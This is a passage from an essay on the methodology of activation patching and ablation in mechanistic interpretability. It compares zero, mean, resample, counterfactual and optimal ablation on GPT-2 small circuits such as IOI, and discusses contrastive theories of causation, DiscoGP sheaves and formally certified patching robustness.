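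*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* shows that the choice of corruption can change which heads are found for IOI. Zhang and Nanda missed most of the three main name movers when they corrupted only the second mention of the repeated name, but almost every variant of their method found all three when they instead corrupted the first mention and the other name. They suggest that replacing the second mention with the other name traces the identity or position of the indirect object, whereas changing the first two names in place shows where the model processes the names. They recommend trying several corruptions.

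*reward-lens* (2026) describes a software library for studying reward models, which score a language model's answers according to human preferences. People have marked one answer in each pair as better, so the pair provides a clean input and a donor. Patching from the rejected answer into the preferred one shows "which components must be intact", and patching the other way shows which components can reverse the model's preference on their own. The library's documentation recommends zeros only when no such pair exists, and warns that they take the network outside its normal range. Zeros are therefore a fallback for when a pair is missing, rather than a way to answer a separate question. The pairs also don't control how the two answers differ, since the preferred answer may be both more accurate and more polite than the rejected one.

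The choice of score is also part of specifying the question. Both guides favour logit difference for IOI partly because a head that raises the logits of all names equally does not affect the difference between "Mary" and "John". This complicates Miller and colleagues' advice about zeros, because a circuit scored by logit difference may pass without the mechanism that makes the model predict a name. To test for that mechanism, the researcher would have to change the score as well as the ablation.

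### Relativity in ordinary causal claims

In the forum discussion, one of the paper's authors conceded that they should have done more to connect ablation with the literature on causality. Neither side appealed to the philosophers who hold that causal claims in general depend on an unstated background. Their view is still a useful comparison because they mostly regard this dependence as ordinary and harmless.

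In *Causes and Conditions*, Mackie (1965) called the background a causal field. *INUS Analysis of Causation*, a handout on his paper, describes it as the region that the cause divides. One of Mackie's examples is a man with skin cancer. Someone who asks what caused the cancer may want to know why he developed it now and not earlier, and the answer could be exposure to radiation. Or they may want to know why he developed it when other men exposed to the same radiation did not. Radiation can't be the answer to this second question, because it doesn't distinguish him from the other men in the field.

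A reference distribution works in much the same way. The model still predicts a name on ABC prompts, so the test treats that prediction as background and does not count the mechanism behind it as part of the circuit.

Other philosophers take the background to be the alternative a speaker has in mind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bas van Fraassen's 1980 work on contrastive explanation inspired the view that every causal claim is implicitly about why one thing happened rather than another. Peter Lipton illustrated the idea with a race at high altitude. The altitude may explain why Johnson won rather than Christie if Johnson, unlike Christie, runs especially well in such conditions, but it cannot explain why Johnson beat Williams if both specialise in such races. Lipton's rule is that an explanation of why P happened rather than Q must cite a cause of P that has no counterpart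 in the case where Q fails to happen. *Contrastive Explanation* (2018) builds this rule into the formal causal models used in research on explainable AI.

Jonathan Schaffer added an alternative to the cause. Weber and De Bal quote the formula from his 2005 paper: "c rather than C* causes e rather than E*". Ablation tests fit this form well. The replacement value is the alternative cause C*, and the logit difference specifies the alternative effect E*. For example, a head's actual output, rather than the replacement, makes the model favour "Mary" rather than "John". On this account, saying only that a head matters for IOI leaves out both C* and E*.

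The contrastive reading can reconcile results that seem to conflict. The forum post *Zero and mean ablation disagree about which head drives this* reports that zero-ablating one attention head reduced the activity of a learned feature by 57%, while mean-ablating the same head raised it by 7%. The post suggests that, given the second result, a proposed circuit linking the head to the feature might not exist. But both results could be correct. The head's output on these prompts may sustain the feature when compared with no output, yet make little difference when compared with the head's average output. Alternatively, the zeros may simply have disrupted later components, and the contrastive reading cannot rule this out.

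Causal claims that are relative in this way are still objective, because the facts determine the answer once someone has specified the field or the alternatives. In *Of Humean Bondage*, Christopher Hitchcock objects to talk of "the" causal relation but not to calling causal relations objective. Weber and De Bal find Schaffer's account useful in law, genetics and physics, though for different reasons in each. Some philosophers reject it, however, and maintain that whether one event caused another does not depend on the context of the conversation.

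The comparison fits some ablations better than others. Lipton's alternatives are things that could have happened, such as Williams winning the race. Replacing activations with zeros or means often puts the network in a state that no prompt produces. Resampled activations do occur on some prompt, but the test combines them with activations from another prompt.

Large sets of donors cause a different problem. According to *Causation and contrast classes*, a claim of the form "c rather than C* causes e rather than E*" is well defined only if all or none of the alternatives in C* stand in the right relation to those in E*. If a circuit works with some donors and fails with others, then on this account there is no definite answer for the set as a whole. Researchers usually report an average in such cases, which hides the differences between donors.

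The interpretability project Mechanistic Validity applies a different philosophical theory to Miller and colleagues' findings: James Woodward's view that a causal relationship should remain stable over a range of interventions. The project therefore treats disagreement between ablation methods as a warning sign, and measures it by how much a component's rank varies from method to method. On the contrastive view, some of this variation is expected, because a component can matter relative to one alternative and not to another. The project acknowledges in its documentation that the measure cannot show which method is correct.

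### How much a question settles

The author who replied to the commenter agreed with the claim and said it was the point they had been trying to make, even though it sounds like a refutation of the view that the ablation determines the task. Both sides accept that the network, the prompts and the ablation together determine which circuit passes the test. They disagree about whether the task comes before the ablation or results from it, and this difference matters only if researchers can state the task without describing an ablation.

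Researchers can sometimes ask what information a circuit has to compute without mentioning replacement values. For example, they can ask whether it has to work out the positions of characters, keep track of which variable a program is using, or decide that the next word should be a name. A researcher who wants the circuit to decide that a name comes next should not use donors that all call for a name. Here the task comes first and an ablation can be wrong for it, which supports the commenter's objection to a literal reading of "the ablation determines the task".

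Such questions can still fit several ablations. Suppose the question is which name the model picks, given that a name comes next. Mean activations and resampled activations from ABC prompts both fit this question, yet the IOI heads scored much higher with means in Zhang, Geng and colleagues' tests. If the aim is to measure the typical case in the commenter's sense, the resampling score is probably the better estimate, as long as it averages over many donors, and the mean-ablation score contains an approximation error.

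But the researcher may instead want to know how the circuit performs when the rest of the network carries no information about particular names, rather than wrong information. Mean ablation comes closer to testing that. Both questions about IOI are reasonable, and asking about "the typical case" does not specify which one is meant, since it could mean either the output for a typical value, f(x, E[y]), or the typical output, E[f(x, y)].

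Even the second of these is incomplete. Suppose two heads outside the circuit output the same number as each other on every input, +1 on half of the inputs and −1 on the rest, and a later component multiplies the two outputs. The product is always 1 if both replacement values come from the same donor input, but it averages 0 if each head has its own randomly chosen donor. The researcher therefore also has to decide whether the replacement should preserve relationships between components.

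Choosing a donor prompt raises the same difficulty. In an IOI sentence where John and Mary go to the store and John gives something away, the answer is "Mary". A researcher who asks why the model answers "Mary" rather than "John" could use a donor in which Mary is the giver. Heimersheim and Nanda describe two such donors. One keeps the names in their original order, which changes both the identity and the position of the right answer. The other also swaps the first two names, which changes the identity but not the position. To choose between them, the researcher has to say whether the circuit should supply the position as well. Other differences between prompts call for further decisions, and a question that settled all of them would amount to a description of the donor, since it would have to specify everything the donor shares with the original prompt and everything it changes.

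A sufficiently detailed question thus determines the ablation because the ablation is already part of the question. Faithfulness still depends on the ablation, but the dependence is now explicit, which would have prevented the mismatch between search and answer key in the X-Proportion experiments. The forum post *Your causal variables are irreducibly subjective* similarly argues that subjective choices in causal interpretability are unavoidable, but harmless as long as researchers share them. Sharing them does not make two papers' scores comparable, though, if the papers address different questions.

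When several ablations fit a question, researchers may still prefer one for other reasons. Zhang and Nanda advise against corrupting prompts with random noise because it produces activations unlike any that occurred during training. This objection applies whatever the researcher's question is.

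## The view that one kind of ablation is the right one

The choice of ablation would matter less if one replacement value correctly represented the absence of a component. Different scores under other ablations would then be measurement errors, and researchers could talk about a circuit's faithfulness without naming a method. Two candidates have serious defenders: a constant fitted to do as little damage as possible, and zero.

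### The best performance without a component

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, start by asking how well the model could have done on a task without a given component. They measure performance by the expected loss relative to the intact model's own outputs, usually as KL divergence. They change only the component's value, because they want to learn about this model and not a retrained one. To count as removing the component, the replacement value must carry no information about the prompt. They use the best result that any such replacement can achieve, because if two replacements both remove all the information but one does more damage, removing the information cannot explain the extra damage.

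In a total ablation, the replacement is statistically independent of the prompt. Zero ablation, mean ablation and resampling from a randomly drawn donor are all total. Counterfactual ablation, which resamples from a donor matched to the prompt, is only partial. For IOI, the matched donor is the same sentence with different names, so the replacement still depends on the prompt's sentence template.

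A replacement can hurt performance through deletion, which removes what the component conveyed about the prompt, or through spoofing, which inserts misleading information. A spoofed value may make the model treat the prompt as a different one, or it may conflict with the signals from other components and push later activations into states that never arose in training. Li and Janson give the example of a classifier that has two possible inputs and assigns probability 1 to the right label for each. If the classifier lost all information about the input, the sensible output would be 0.5 for each label, and the KL divergence from the original output would be ln 2, or about 0.69 nats. If it received the activation from the other input instead, it would assign probability 1 to the wrong label, and the KL divergence would be infinite.

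To keep spoofing to a minimum, Li and Janson replace the component with the constant that does the least damage. Let M(x, a) be the model's output on prompt x with the component fixed at a, and let L be the loss. Then

g(a) = E_x[ L(M(x, a), M(x)) ]

a* = the value of a that minimises g(a)

No total ablation has a lower expected loss than this one. A total ablation draws its replacement A independently of the prompt, so its expected loss is the average of g(A) over the possible draws. That average cannot be lower than g(a*), the minimum of g. The argument fails for counterfactual ablation, where the replacement depends on the prompt and can carry useful information.

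Li and Janson conclude that any loss beyond g(a*) under another total ablation is due to spoofing. Some spoofing may remain even at a*, because a component that always signals something definite may have no neutral value. If the rest of the network responds linearly to the component and the loss is squared error, a* is the mean. Optimal ablation therefore extends mean ablation to nonlinear networks.

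Li and Janson's account also makes more precise the complaint that ablation takes a network outside its normal range. Activations depend so closely on one another that changing any of them almost always creates a combination that no prompt would produce. Li and Janson's concern is whether the new value gives later components false information.

### Single components and whole circuits

Li and Janson ablated each of GPT-2 small's attention heads and MLPs in turn on IOI prompts. The "gap" is the loss that each ablation causes.

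| Ablation | Optimal gap as a share of this gap (median component) | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 | 0.0584 |
| Mean | 33.0% | 0.825 | 0.0405 |
| Resample | 17.7% | 0.828 | 0.0559 |
| Counterfactual | 88.9% | 1 | 0.0296 |
| Optimal | 100% | 0.907 | 0.0035 |

For a typical component, most of the damage from zeros, means or random donors is therefore avoidable. Li and Janson regard counterfactual ablation as the best earlier measure of deletion, because a matched donor rarely contradicts the rest of the prompt. Its ranking of the components is also the closest to that of optimal ablation, but a rank correlation can easily hide differences in the sizes of the gaps. Although the two methods give close gaps for the median component, the average counterfactual gap is more than eight times the average optimal gap, so they must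 differ greatly on some of the components whose ablation does the most damage.

Optimal ablation is also easier to apply to new tasks, because it doesn't need matched pairs of prompts. A researcher studying the effect of the word "not" might pair "Paris is a city in the country of" with "Paris is not a city in the country of". The extra word shifts every later token by one position, so patching from the second prompt into the first would replace the activation for "city" with the activation for "a".

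For whole circuits, Li and Janson used a search that simultaneously learns which edges to keep and which constants to insert. They tested it on IOI and on Greater-Than, in which the model completes "The conflict started in 1812 and ended in 18" with a later year. With 1,000 edges, the best IOI circuits under optimal ablation had 32% lower loss than those under counterfactual ablation, 62% lower than those under mean ablation and 88% lower than those under resampling.

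The circuits that earlier researchers had found by hand also came closer to the best circuits under optimal ablation than under the other ablations. Under optimal ablation, the best circuits of the same size had a loss only 29% lower than the manual circuits for IOI and 42% lower for Greater-Than. Under the other ablations, the search found circuits with fewer edges than the manual ones and a loss 84–85% lower for IOI and 70–84% lower for Greater-Than. Li and Janson argue that the manual circuits rest on a detailed understanding of the model and probably contain the important components, so a measure on which they do badly is likely to be distorted by spoofing. Another explanation is that the fitted constants make up for missing components, which would also narrow the gap.

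### Whether fitting constants is a kind of training

A constant that replaces a component's output works like a bias term, a fixed number that a network learns in training. Some methods for shrinking networks remove a block and train a constant in its place so that the smaller network still performs well. This suits an engineer, but someone who wants to know how the original network works has reason to worry that some of the performance comes from the constants rather than from the components that remain.

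In the circuit experiments, Li and Janson fitted one constant vector for each component of GPT-2 small. Each vector has 64 dimensions for an attention head and 768 for an MLP, which makes about 18,000 fitted numbers in a model with more than 100 million weights. They decided against fitting a constant for each edge, partly because separate constants might give the network extra computing capacity.

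Li and Janson also checked whether the fitted constants could make arbitrary circuits work. Random IOI circuits of 400 to 500 edges had an average loss of 2.723 under optimal ablation, compared with 0.176 for a circuit found by the search. Under mean ablation the figures were 4.529 and 0.264. The constants help random circuits somewhat but fall far short of making them do the task. To save time, Li and Janson fitted the constants for this check on 200 batches of prompts instead of the usual 10,000, though a smaller test suggested that further fitting would not help the random circuits much.

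This is good evidence against the idea that the constants create the network's ability to do the task from nothing, but weaker evidence that the search finds the circuits the intact model uses. The search chooses edges and constants together, so it could find a route that works only with those constants. Li and Janson acknowledge that optimal ablation may bring out mechanisms the model was not using, but they consider this unlikely for complex tasks because keeping many dormant mechanisms would waste capacity. However, the IOI circuit's backup heads are largely dormant mechanisms of this kind, so the best performance the model *could* have achieved without a component may depend on parts that contribute almost nothing when the model runs normally.

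### What the optimal constant depends on

The constant a* minimises an average over a chosen set of prompts, so it depends on that set, much as a mean does. Constants fitted on IOI prompts, like means taken over them, can raise the scores of names in general, so the circuit does not need a mechanism for predicting that a name comes next. If the prompts also included sentences that continue with a verb or a number, the same constants would worsen the predictions on those sentences, and the circuit might need to include the mechanism that distinguishes these cases.

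The choice of loss matters too. In the earlier example, a head outputs +1 or −1 equally often and the component after it turns negative numbers into zero, so the intact model outputs 1 or 0. The errors under each replacement are as follows.

| Replacement | Expected squared error | Expected absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (both zero and mean ablation) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| +1 or −1 from a random donor | 0.5 | 0.5 |
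| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

With squared error, 0.5 is the optimal constant, and by Li and Janson's reasoning half of the loss under zero ablation is spoofing. With absolute error, no constant does better than zero, so none of the loss is spoofing. The network and the replacements are the same in both columns, so how much of the loss counts as spoofing depends partly on how one scores errors.

A similar choice has already produced two versions of the method. Li and Janson compare the ablated model's outputs with the intact model's, not with the correct answers. They point out that a circuit judged by correct answers could outperform the whole model by leaving out mechanisms that hurt the model's performance on the task but help to explain its behaviour. In *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) instead fitted the constants to the correct answers.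 They did this before searching for circuits, because doing both together would have taken too much computation.

Which replacements are permitted matters most for the dispute over X-Proportion, the compiled model in which zero ablation and resampling give different circuits. The disputed edge carries each character's position in the string to an attention head. If the experimenter may fit a separate constant for each position, the constants can encode the positions, and the circuit does not need the edge, as under resampling. A single constant for all positions cannot encode them, so the circuit needs the edge, as under zero ablation.

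Li and Janson fitted a separate constant for each position when they ablated single components, but one constant for all positions when they searched for circuits, partly to show that the method does not require prompts with matching structures. Both versions satisfy their definition of total ablation, so the definition does not settle the X-Proportion case. The proof that no total ablation does better holds only if the fitted constants can take every value available to the rival method. A single constant for all positions is therefore not guaranteed to beat means computed separately for each position, although it did in their experiments.

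The best constants also change with the circuit, since the least harmful value for one component depends on which other components the experimenter has ablated. Li and Janson therefore refit the constants for each circuit they evaluate. They could not use ACDC to search under optimal ablation, because ACDC tests so many candidate circuits that refitting the constants for each one would take too long.

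They claim only that the method is canonical "in a certain sense", and they concede that there may be no rigorous way to show that one measure of importance is the correct one. Given the prompts, the loss function and the permitted replacements, optimal ablation achieves the smallest possible loss. But the researcher still has to choose all three, and in X-Proportion the choice of permitted replacements decides which circuit is correct.

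Later work has not made optimal ablation the standard. Mueller and colleagues used optimal, mean and counterfactual ablation to estimate the importance of edges. They scored the resulting circuits by how much their performance differed from the intact model's over a range of circuit sizes, with 0 as the best score. For IOI in GPT-2 small, the circuits scored 0.30 with optimal ablation, 0.29 with mean ablation and 0.03 with counterfactual ablation. They expected counterfactual ablation to score best because they also used it to evaluate the circuits.

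They also trained a model to contain a known circuit, which let them check instead how well each method ranked that circuit's edges above the others. With the same search algorithm, mean ablation scored 0.78, optimal ablation 0.77 and counterfactual ablation 0.73, where 1 is perfect. Counterfactual ablation's large advantage thus disappeared when the scoring did not use it. Optimal ablation did no better than mean ablation on either test, though neither test used the joint search that Li and Janson recommend.

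Mueller and colleagues fix one counterfactual donor for each prompt in their benchmark because, they argue, the donor largely defines the task. This makes scores comparable by convention, without claiming that the chosen ablation is the correct one. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* lists optimal ablation as an alternative to zero ablation but does not test it.

### Circuits that run on their own

Defenders of zero ablation instead expect a circuit to work on its own. In *Sheaf Discovery with Joint Computation Graph Pruning and Flexible Granularity*, Yu, Niu and colleagues (2025) write that for nearly all purposes "circuits are not worth discovering if they cannot operate by themselves". They introduce the term "sheaf" for a set of edges and weights that still performs the task when everything else is set to zero. On this view, a circuit that needs means or donor activations from the rest of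 the network is incomplete.

Their algorithm, DiscoGP, learns a mask that switches each edge and each weight on or off. It uses gradient descent to minimise a weighted sum of three losses:

L = L_fidelity + λ_c · L_complete + λ_s · L_sparse

The first term is low when the sheaf gives the intact model's answers. The second is low when the rest of the network, without the sheaf, spreads its probability evenly over the possible answers. The third is low when the sheaf is small. The two λs set the terms' relative importance. On IOI, DiscoGP found a sheaf with 2.03% of GPT-2 small's edges and 1.79% of its weights that chose the right name on every prompt. The rest of the network was right 49.2% of the time, about chance.

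Yu and colleagues tested a circuit found by ACDC, with 2.45% of the edges, by setting everything else to zero. It gave the right name only 51.6% of the time. ACDC normally searches with patched activations, so part of this failure could come from using one ablation to search and another to test. But ACDC also scored 51.6% in a comparison that used mean ablation, where DiscoGP again scored 100%, so the difference between zeros and means cannot explain the whole result.

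This standard is practical because it needs no donor prompts or averages, and because a sheaf is a smaller network that a researcher can run and modify. Yu and colleagues combined pairs of sheaves for different grammatical tasks by keeping everything that belonged to either. The combined sheaves performed the individual tasks with 80% to 100% accuracy, which suggests that the parts are somewhat modular. *Sparse Weight and Edge Circuit Discovery in Transformer-based Acoustic Models* (2026) later applied DiscoGP to models that process sound. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) also use zero ablation by default in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, though they find that one task can have several almost separate sheaves.

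The concern about fitting also applies to DiscoGP. It inserts no constants, but it chooses which of tens of millions of weights to keep so that they perform the task with everything else set to zero. A sheaf that works alone shows that the network's weights contain a smaller network capable of the task, but not that the intact model performs the task in the same way.

### The case for and against zero

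*Functional Faithfulness in the Wild* (Yu, Niu and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the DiscoGP work, gives the fullest defence of zero ablation. Yu and colleagues call it the most stringent form of ablation because other replacements often keep traces of the original input. They reject the objection that zeros take the network too far from normal activations. Wang and colleagues had found the results of zero ablation noisy, which Yu and colleagues attribute to a weakness in Wang and colleagues' method of finding circuits, not in zero ablation.

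Yu and colleagues measured how similar the signals on each edge were before and after replacement. For IOI, the average cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing in the same direction, was 0.943 when the replacements were mean activations, 0.996 when they came from a corrupted prompt, and 0.597 when they came from an unrelated sentence. They conclude that ablated edges may still carry a substantial amount of information about the task.

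The high similarity in these measurements does not show that anything specific to the original prompt survives. In the subject-verb agreement example, the head outputs (5, +1) for plural subjects and (5, −1) for singular ones. The cosine similarity between these vectors is 24/26, or about 0.92, because they share the 5, even though replacing one with the other reverses the only information about the subject.

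The strongest objection to zero-ablation is that its effect can depend on how one writes the network down. A researcher could rewrite the network so that this head outputs (0, +1) or (0, −1) and a fixed bias elsewhere supplies the 5. The new network would give the same output as the old one on every prompt, but zero-ablating the head would remove the 5 only from the old network.

Each attention head in GPT-2 adds a fixed bias to the values it reads. Because the head's attention weights sum to 1, this bias adds the same constant to its output on every prompt. Moving that constant into the layer's shared output bias would leave the model's behaviour unchanged but alter the effect of zeroing the head. Mean, resample and optimal ablation give the same results for both versions, because their replacement values shift by the same constant as the head's output.

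Zero would better represent a component's absence if later components had learned to treat it that way. Li and Janson note that dropout, which randomly sets activations to zero during training, can teach a network to do so. But retraining with dropout changes the model and encourages it to spread the same computation over many components, which makes circuits harder to isolate.

Zero ablation also requires researchers to choose which activations to zero and how to score the result. Li and Janson do not zero activations at the padding token that starts every prompt, because heads may attend to it when nothing else in the sentence matters, and its activations are the same for every prompt. Yu and colleagues measure accuracy on the task and object to KL divergence over the whole vocabulary, because it penalises a circuit for losing unrelated abilities. But a sheaf can pass on IOI accuracy, as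 it can on logit difference, without the mechanism that makes the model predict a name, even when everything outside the sheaf is set to zero.

Researchers claim less for many published circuits than for sheaves. Senthil Kumar states that the edge counts in *Circuit Condensation* do not imply that a circuit works with all other activity set to zero. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that circuits for subject-verb agreement had an accuracy of only 0.33 to 0.51 under zero ablation. They take this as a sign that zeros leave too little signal for comparing circuits, but by the standalone standard it would mean that the circuits are incomplete.

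The two sides disagree about how to treat a signal that is the same on every prompt. Zero ablation removes the head's constant 5, which may lower performance. Li and Janson call this avoidable damage spoofing, because a better constant would restore performance without revealing anything about the prompt. Yu and colleagues take the damage as evidence that the circuit depends on something outside itself. Both descriptions fit the same measurements, so more ablation experiments can't decide between them. The choice depends on whether the circuit is supposed to explain how the model responds to differences between prompts or to contain everything needed to perform the task.

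## The view that a circuit must hold up under every admissible ablation

A researcher can choose one kind of replacement as the right one, as in zero ablation or optimal ablation, or can call a circuit faithful only if it matches the intact model under every replacement in some permitted set. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, formalized the second definition and found a way to prove that a circuit meets it. They object that zeros, means and sampled donors test a circuit at only a few isolated points, so a circuit that passes might fail under a slightly different replacement.

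### Varying the patch or varying the input

The definition starts from a few reference inputs xⱼ and a continuous range of inputs Z, such as all images that differ from a given photograph by at most 0.01 in every pixel. As the input moves through Z, the circuit's complement C̄ takes on a range of activation patterns, H(Z). The circuit is patching-robust if

‖M(xⱼ | do(C̄ = α)) − M(xⱼ)‖ ≤ δ for every pattern α in H(Z) and every xⱼ

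where M is the intact model and δ a tolerance. The circuit processes the reference input while the rest of the network behaves as it would on some other input in Z, and the output must never move by more than δ. Optimal ablation judges a circuit by the least damaging constant, whereas this definition judges it by the most damaging pattern in the set.

Input robustness reverses the roles. The experimenter fixes one pattern α for the complement and lets the input vary:

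‖M(z | do(C̄ = α)) − M(z)‖ ≤ δ for every z in Z

An input-robust circuit is still faithful only relative to α, which Hadad and colleagues set to zero in their experiments. Only patching robustness concerns the choice of ablation.

Requiring a circuit to hold up under every admissible ablation has some advantages over scoring it under one. A circuit that works with some donors but not others fails, so an average can't hide the bad cases. Each pattern of replacement activations also comes from a single input, so if two heads outside the circuit always output the same number, the test never gives them different numbers. Results over nested domains are comparable too, because a circuit that is robust over a wide domain is also robust over any narrower domain inside it, whereas passing a test with zeros implies nothing about passing one with means.

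However, "every admissible ablation" can exclude mean and zero ablation. In the subject-verb example, the head outputs (5, +1) or (5, −1), depending on the sentence. If Z consists of such sentences, H(Z) contains neither the mean (5, 0) nor the zero vector, because no sentence produces either. A circuit could therefore be patching-robust and still fail under both mean and zero ablation.

### Proving robustness with a siamese encoding

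A network verifier is a program that tries to prove that no input in a permitted set leads a network to a forbidden output. Verifiers usually analyze one run of one network, but patching robustness involves two runs, one on the reference input and one on the donor. Hadad and colleagues therefore join two copies of the model into one larger network, which they call a siamese encoding.

The first copy is the full model, and it receives the donor z. The second copy runs the circuit on xⱼ, and each of its components outside the circuit takes its activation from the same component in the first copy. The experimenter holds xⱼ fixed, lets z range over Z, and uses the verifier to check whether the second copy's output can differ from M(xⱼ) by more than δ. To certify input robustness, the experimenter feeds the same z to both copies and holds the components outside the circuit at constant values.

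The verifier, α,β-CROWN, calculates bounds on what each layer can output and splits the problem into smaller cases when the bounds are too loose. This lets it cover infinitely many donors without running each one. The search for a circuit starts with the whole network and drops a component only if the verifier certifies what remains. A component also stays if the verifier runs out of time, usually after 45 seconds, so a certified circuit may be larger than necessary.

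Removing components one at a time can also miss a pair that could be removed together. Hadad and colleagues prove that this cannot happen when a circuit must be robust to both inputs and patches, if two conditions hold. The patching domain must contain the input domain, and any two partial activation patterns that occur separately must also be able to occur together. The second condition is hard to meet because the first layer's activations determine the second layer's, so a first-layer pattern from one image cannot generally occur with a second-layer pattern from another. The guarantee that no part of the circuit is superfluous depends on this condition, although the certificates of robustness do not.

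### Certified circuits in small image models

Hadad and colleagues tested the method on four image models. They measured the change in the score for the correct class, or in the single output of TaxiNet, a model that helps steer a taxiing aircraft. Each search used three images, and Z was a small neighbourhood around the image under test. For comparison, they searched for circuits using zero and mean ablation, then checked how many of those circuits were patching-robust.

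| Model | Components | Found with zeros: size (share robust) | Found with means: size (share robust) | Certified size | Time per certified circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 34 neurons | 20.0 (58.0%) | 19.2 (55.7%) | 17.0 | 12 minutes |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 48 filters | 32.6 (38.0%) | 33.4 (40.5%) | 34.3 | 48 minutes |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 72 filters | 65.1 (46.4%) | 64.1 (33.3%) | 65.6 | 90 minutes |
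| TaxiNet (runway images) | 8 filters | 5.8 (57.1%) | 5.4 (63.3%) | 5.4 | 3 minutes |

The sizes are averages. The MNIST network has layers of 13, 11 and 10 neurons, or 34 in total, although the paper also gives the total as 31. The shares exclude circuits that the verifier could not settle in time, which were 31% of the cases for CIFAR-10. The ordinary searches took less than a second.

Circuits found with zero or mean ablation often fail even though they are about as large as the certified ones, so size alone does not explain the failures. The results for input robustness are similar. Circuits that researchers would accept after checking sample images were robust over the neighbourhood around those images in 9.5% to 46.5% of cases, depending on the model. The certified circuits had only about one to three more components on average.

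For MNIST, the certified circuits are smaller than those found with zero ablation, whereas a stricter test would normally give larger ones. This is probably because the donors are slightly altered copies of the image under test, so the complement still carries nearly all the information about that image and can still contribute much to the model's output. Zero ablation removes that information. The two tests therefore impose different requirements, and neither is simply a stricter version of the other.

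### Searching for the worst case in language models

Nobody has certified the IOI circuit in this way, but one can look for donors that break it. In 2024, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso paired 1,000 prompts with 1,000 donors for each of three published circuits and measured the KL divergence between circuit and model on all million pairs. Any donor could go with any prompt, so an IOI donor might mention a different place and object as well as different names. They then repeated the test with a million matched pairs, in which the IOI donor kept the prompt's place and object, and the Greater-Than donor kept its event and century.

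| Circuit | Any donor: mean | Any donor: worst | Matched donor: mean | Matched donor: worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 5.15 | 14.64 | 0.59 | 8.83 |
| Docstring | 3.91 | 12.07 | 1.38 | 9.97 |
| Greater-Than | 2.09 | 5.31 | 0.08 | 0.60 |

For IOI, restricting the donors reduces the average divergence almost ninefold. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso defend the wider set of donors by arguing that the published explanation of the circuit does not mention places or objects, so changing them should do no harm. This is a good argument against that explanation, but the choice of permitted donors affects the average score more than many of the reported differences between circuits do.

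The individual failures differ too. In one of the worst cases with unrestricted donors, the original prompt has Sean giving a basketball to someone after he and Tiffany go to the house, and the model predicts "Tiffany". The donor prompt has Daniel giving a drink after Samuel and Adam go to the garden, and the circuit predicts "them", which would sensibly complete the donor prompt. "Them" was the circuit's top prediction in eight of the ten worst cases. The complement seems to be supplying the donor's answer, which Li and Janson would call spoofing. Similarly, the same function was the donor in seven of the ten worst Docstring cases. It has an argument called "file", and the circuit often predicted "file" although the original prompt did not contain it.

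With matched donors, the circuit instead repeated the giver's name in all ten of the worst IOI cases listed, as if "Jacob gave a necklace to" should end in "Jacob". Most of the donors did not contain the repeated name, so these errors are harder to blame on the donor and count more clearly against the circuit. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso also suspected that romantic objects such as kisses and necklaces activate components outside the circuit, though four of the ten worst cases with unrestricted donors involved a basketball.

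Sampling cannot rule out a worse case outside the sample. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso calculate that 1,049 independent pairs are enough for the sample's 99.5th percentile to be an upper bound, with 95% confidence, on the true 99th percentile of the divergence. The remaining 1% of pairs could be arbitrarily bad, and a verifier would have to cover those as well.

Later work has varied the prompts in a similar way. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), an IOI circuit found on sentences with two people scored 0.07 for faithfulness on such sentences and −0.62 on sentences with three. This is weak evidence about transfer, because the first score was already close to zero. *CircuitKIT* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026), a software library for circuit analysis, takes a more modest approach and reports six checks, because a single score depends on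 the ablation. Using several checks makes this dependence visible, but a researcher still has to decide what to conclude when the checks disagree.

### Stability when the dataset changes

The word "certified" has a different meaning in the work of Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*. They ask whether a search would select the same components if someone had added, removed or swapped a few of the examples that define the task. Their method deletes examples at random, runs the search on what is left, and repeats this 1,000 times. A component enters the circuit if the search selects it in more than a share τ of the runs, with a margin for sampling error. The method excludes it if the search leaves it out equally often, and otherwise abstains, which also keeps it out of the circuit. If each example has probability p of deletion, the certified decisions hold for any dataset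 within

r = ⌊log(1.5 − τ) / log p⌋

edits of the original, with 99.9% confidence. With p = 0.6 and τ = 0.95, r is 1. On IOI in GPT-2 small, the certified circuit was right on every prompt with 12.9% of the edges, whereas the ordinary search needed 30%.

This guarantee covers the list of components, but it applies only for a fixed ablation. The image experiments, for instance, always set the channels outside the circuit to zero. A list that stays the same under small changes to the dataset could still change completely if the experimenter replaced those channels with their means instead.

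The guarantee does not make a circuit faithful either. On ImageNet-A, a collection of difficult photographs, the intact model was right 7% of the time and the certified circuits 94%. Anani and colleagues count this as a success because they measure how well a circuit recognises its class. But such a circuit is badly unfaithful when judged by how closely it reproduces the intact model.

### What the choice of domain decides

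With patching robustness, the researcher doesn't have to choose a particular replacement but does have to choose Z. Hadad and colleagues varied the size of the neighbourhood, which shows how much the result depends on that size.

| Largest change per pixel | MNIST: certified size (of 34) | MNIST: zero-ablation circuits that pass | TaxiNet: certified size (of 8) | TaxiNet: zero-ablation circuits that pass |
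|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 11.3 | 87.0% | 4.6 | 93.0% |
| 0.010 | 17.0 | 58.0% | 5.4 | 57.1% |
| 0.050 | 23.2 | 1.2% | 7.1 | 0.0% |

As the neighbourhood grows, the certified MNIST circuit doubles in size, and nearly all the circuits found with zero ablation go from passing to failing. If Z contains only the reference input, every replacement equals the activation it replaces, so every circuit passes, including one with no components. Something close to this happened in one MNIST run that required both kinds of robustness. The search removed every component, and Hadad and colleagues left the case out of their results. With the neighbourhood fixed at 0.010, raising the tolerance δ from 0.25 to 1 reduced the average MNIST circuit from 19.4 neurons to 11.4.

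Z thus plays the same role as the reference distribution in mean and resample ablation, except that the circuit must now withstand the variation across Z as well as supply whatever varies. For example, if Z were widened from IOI-like sentences to include ones that continue with a verb, the circuit would probably have to include the mechanism that predicts that a name comes next.

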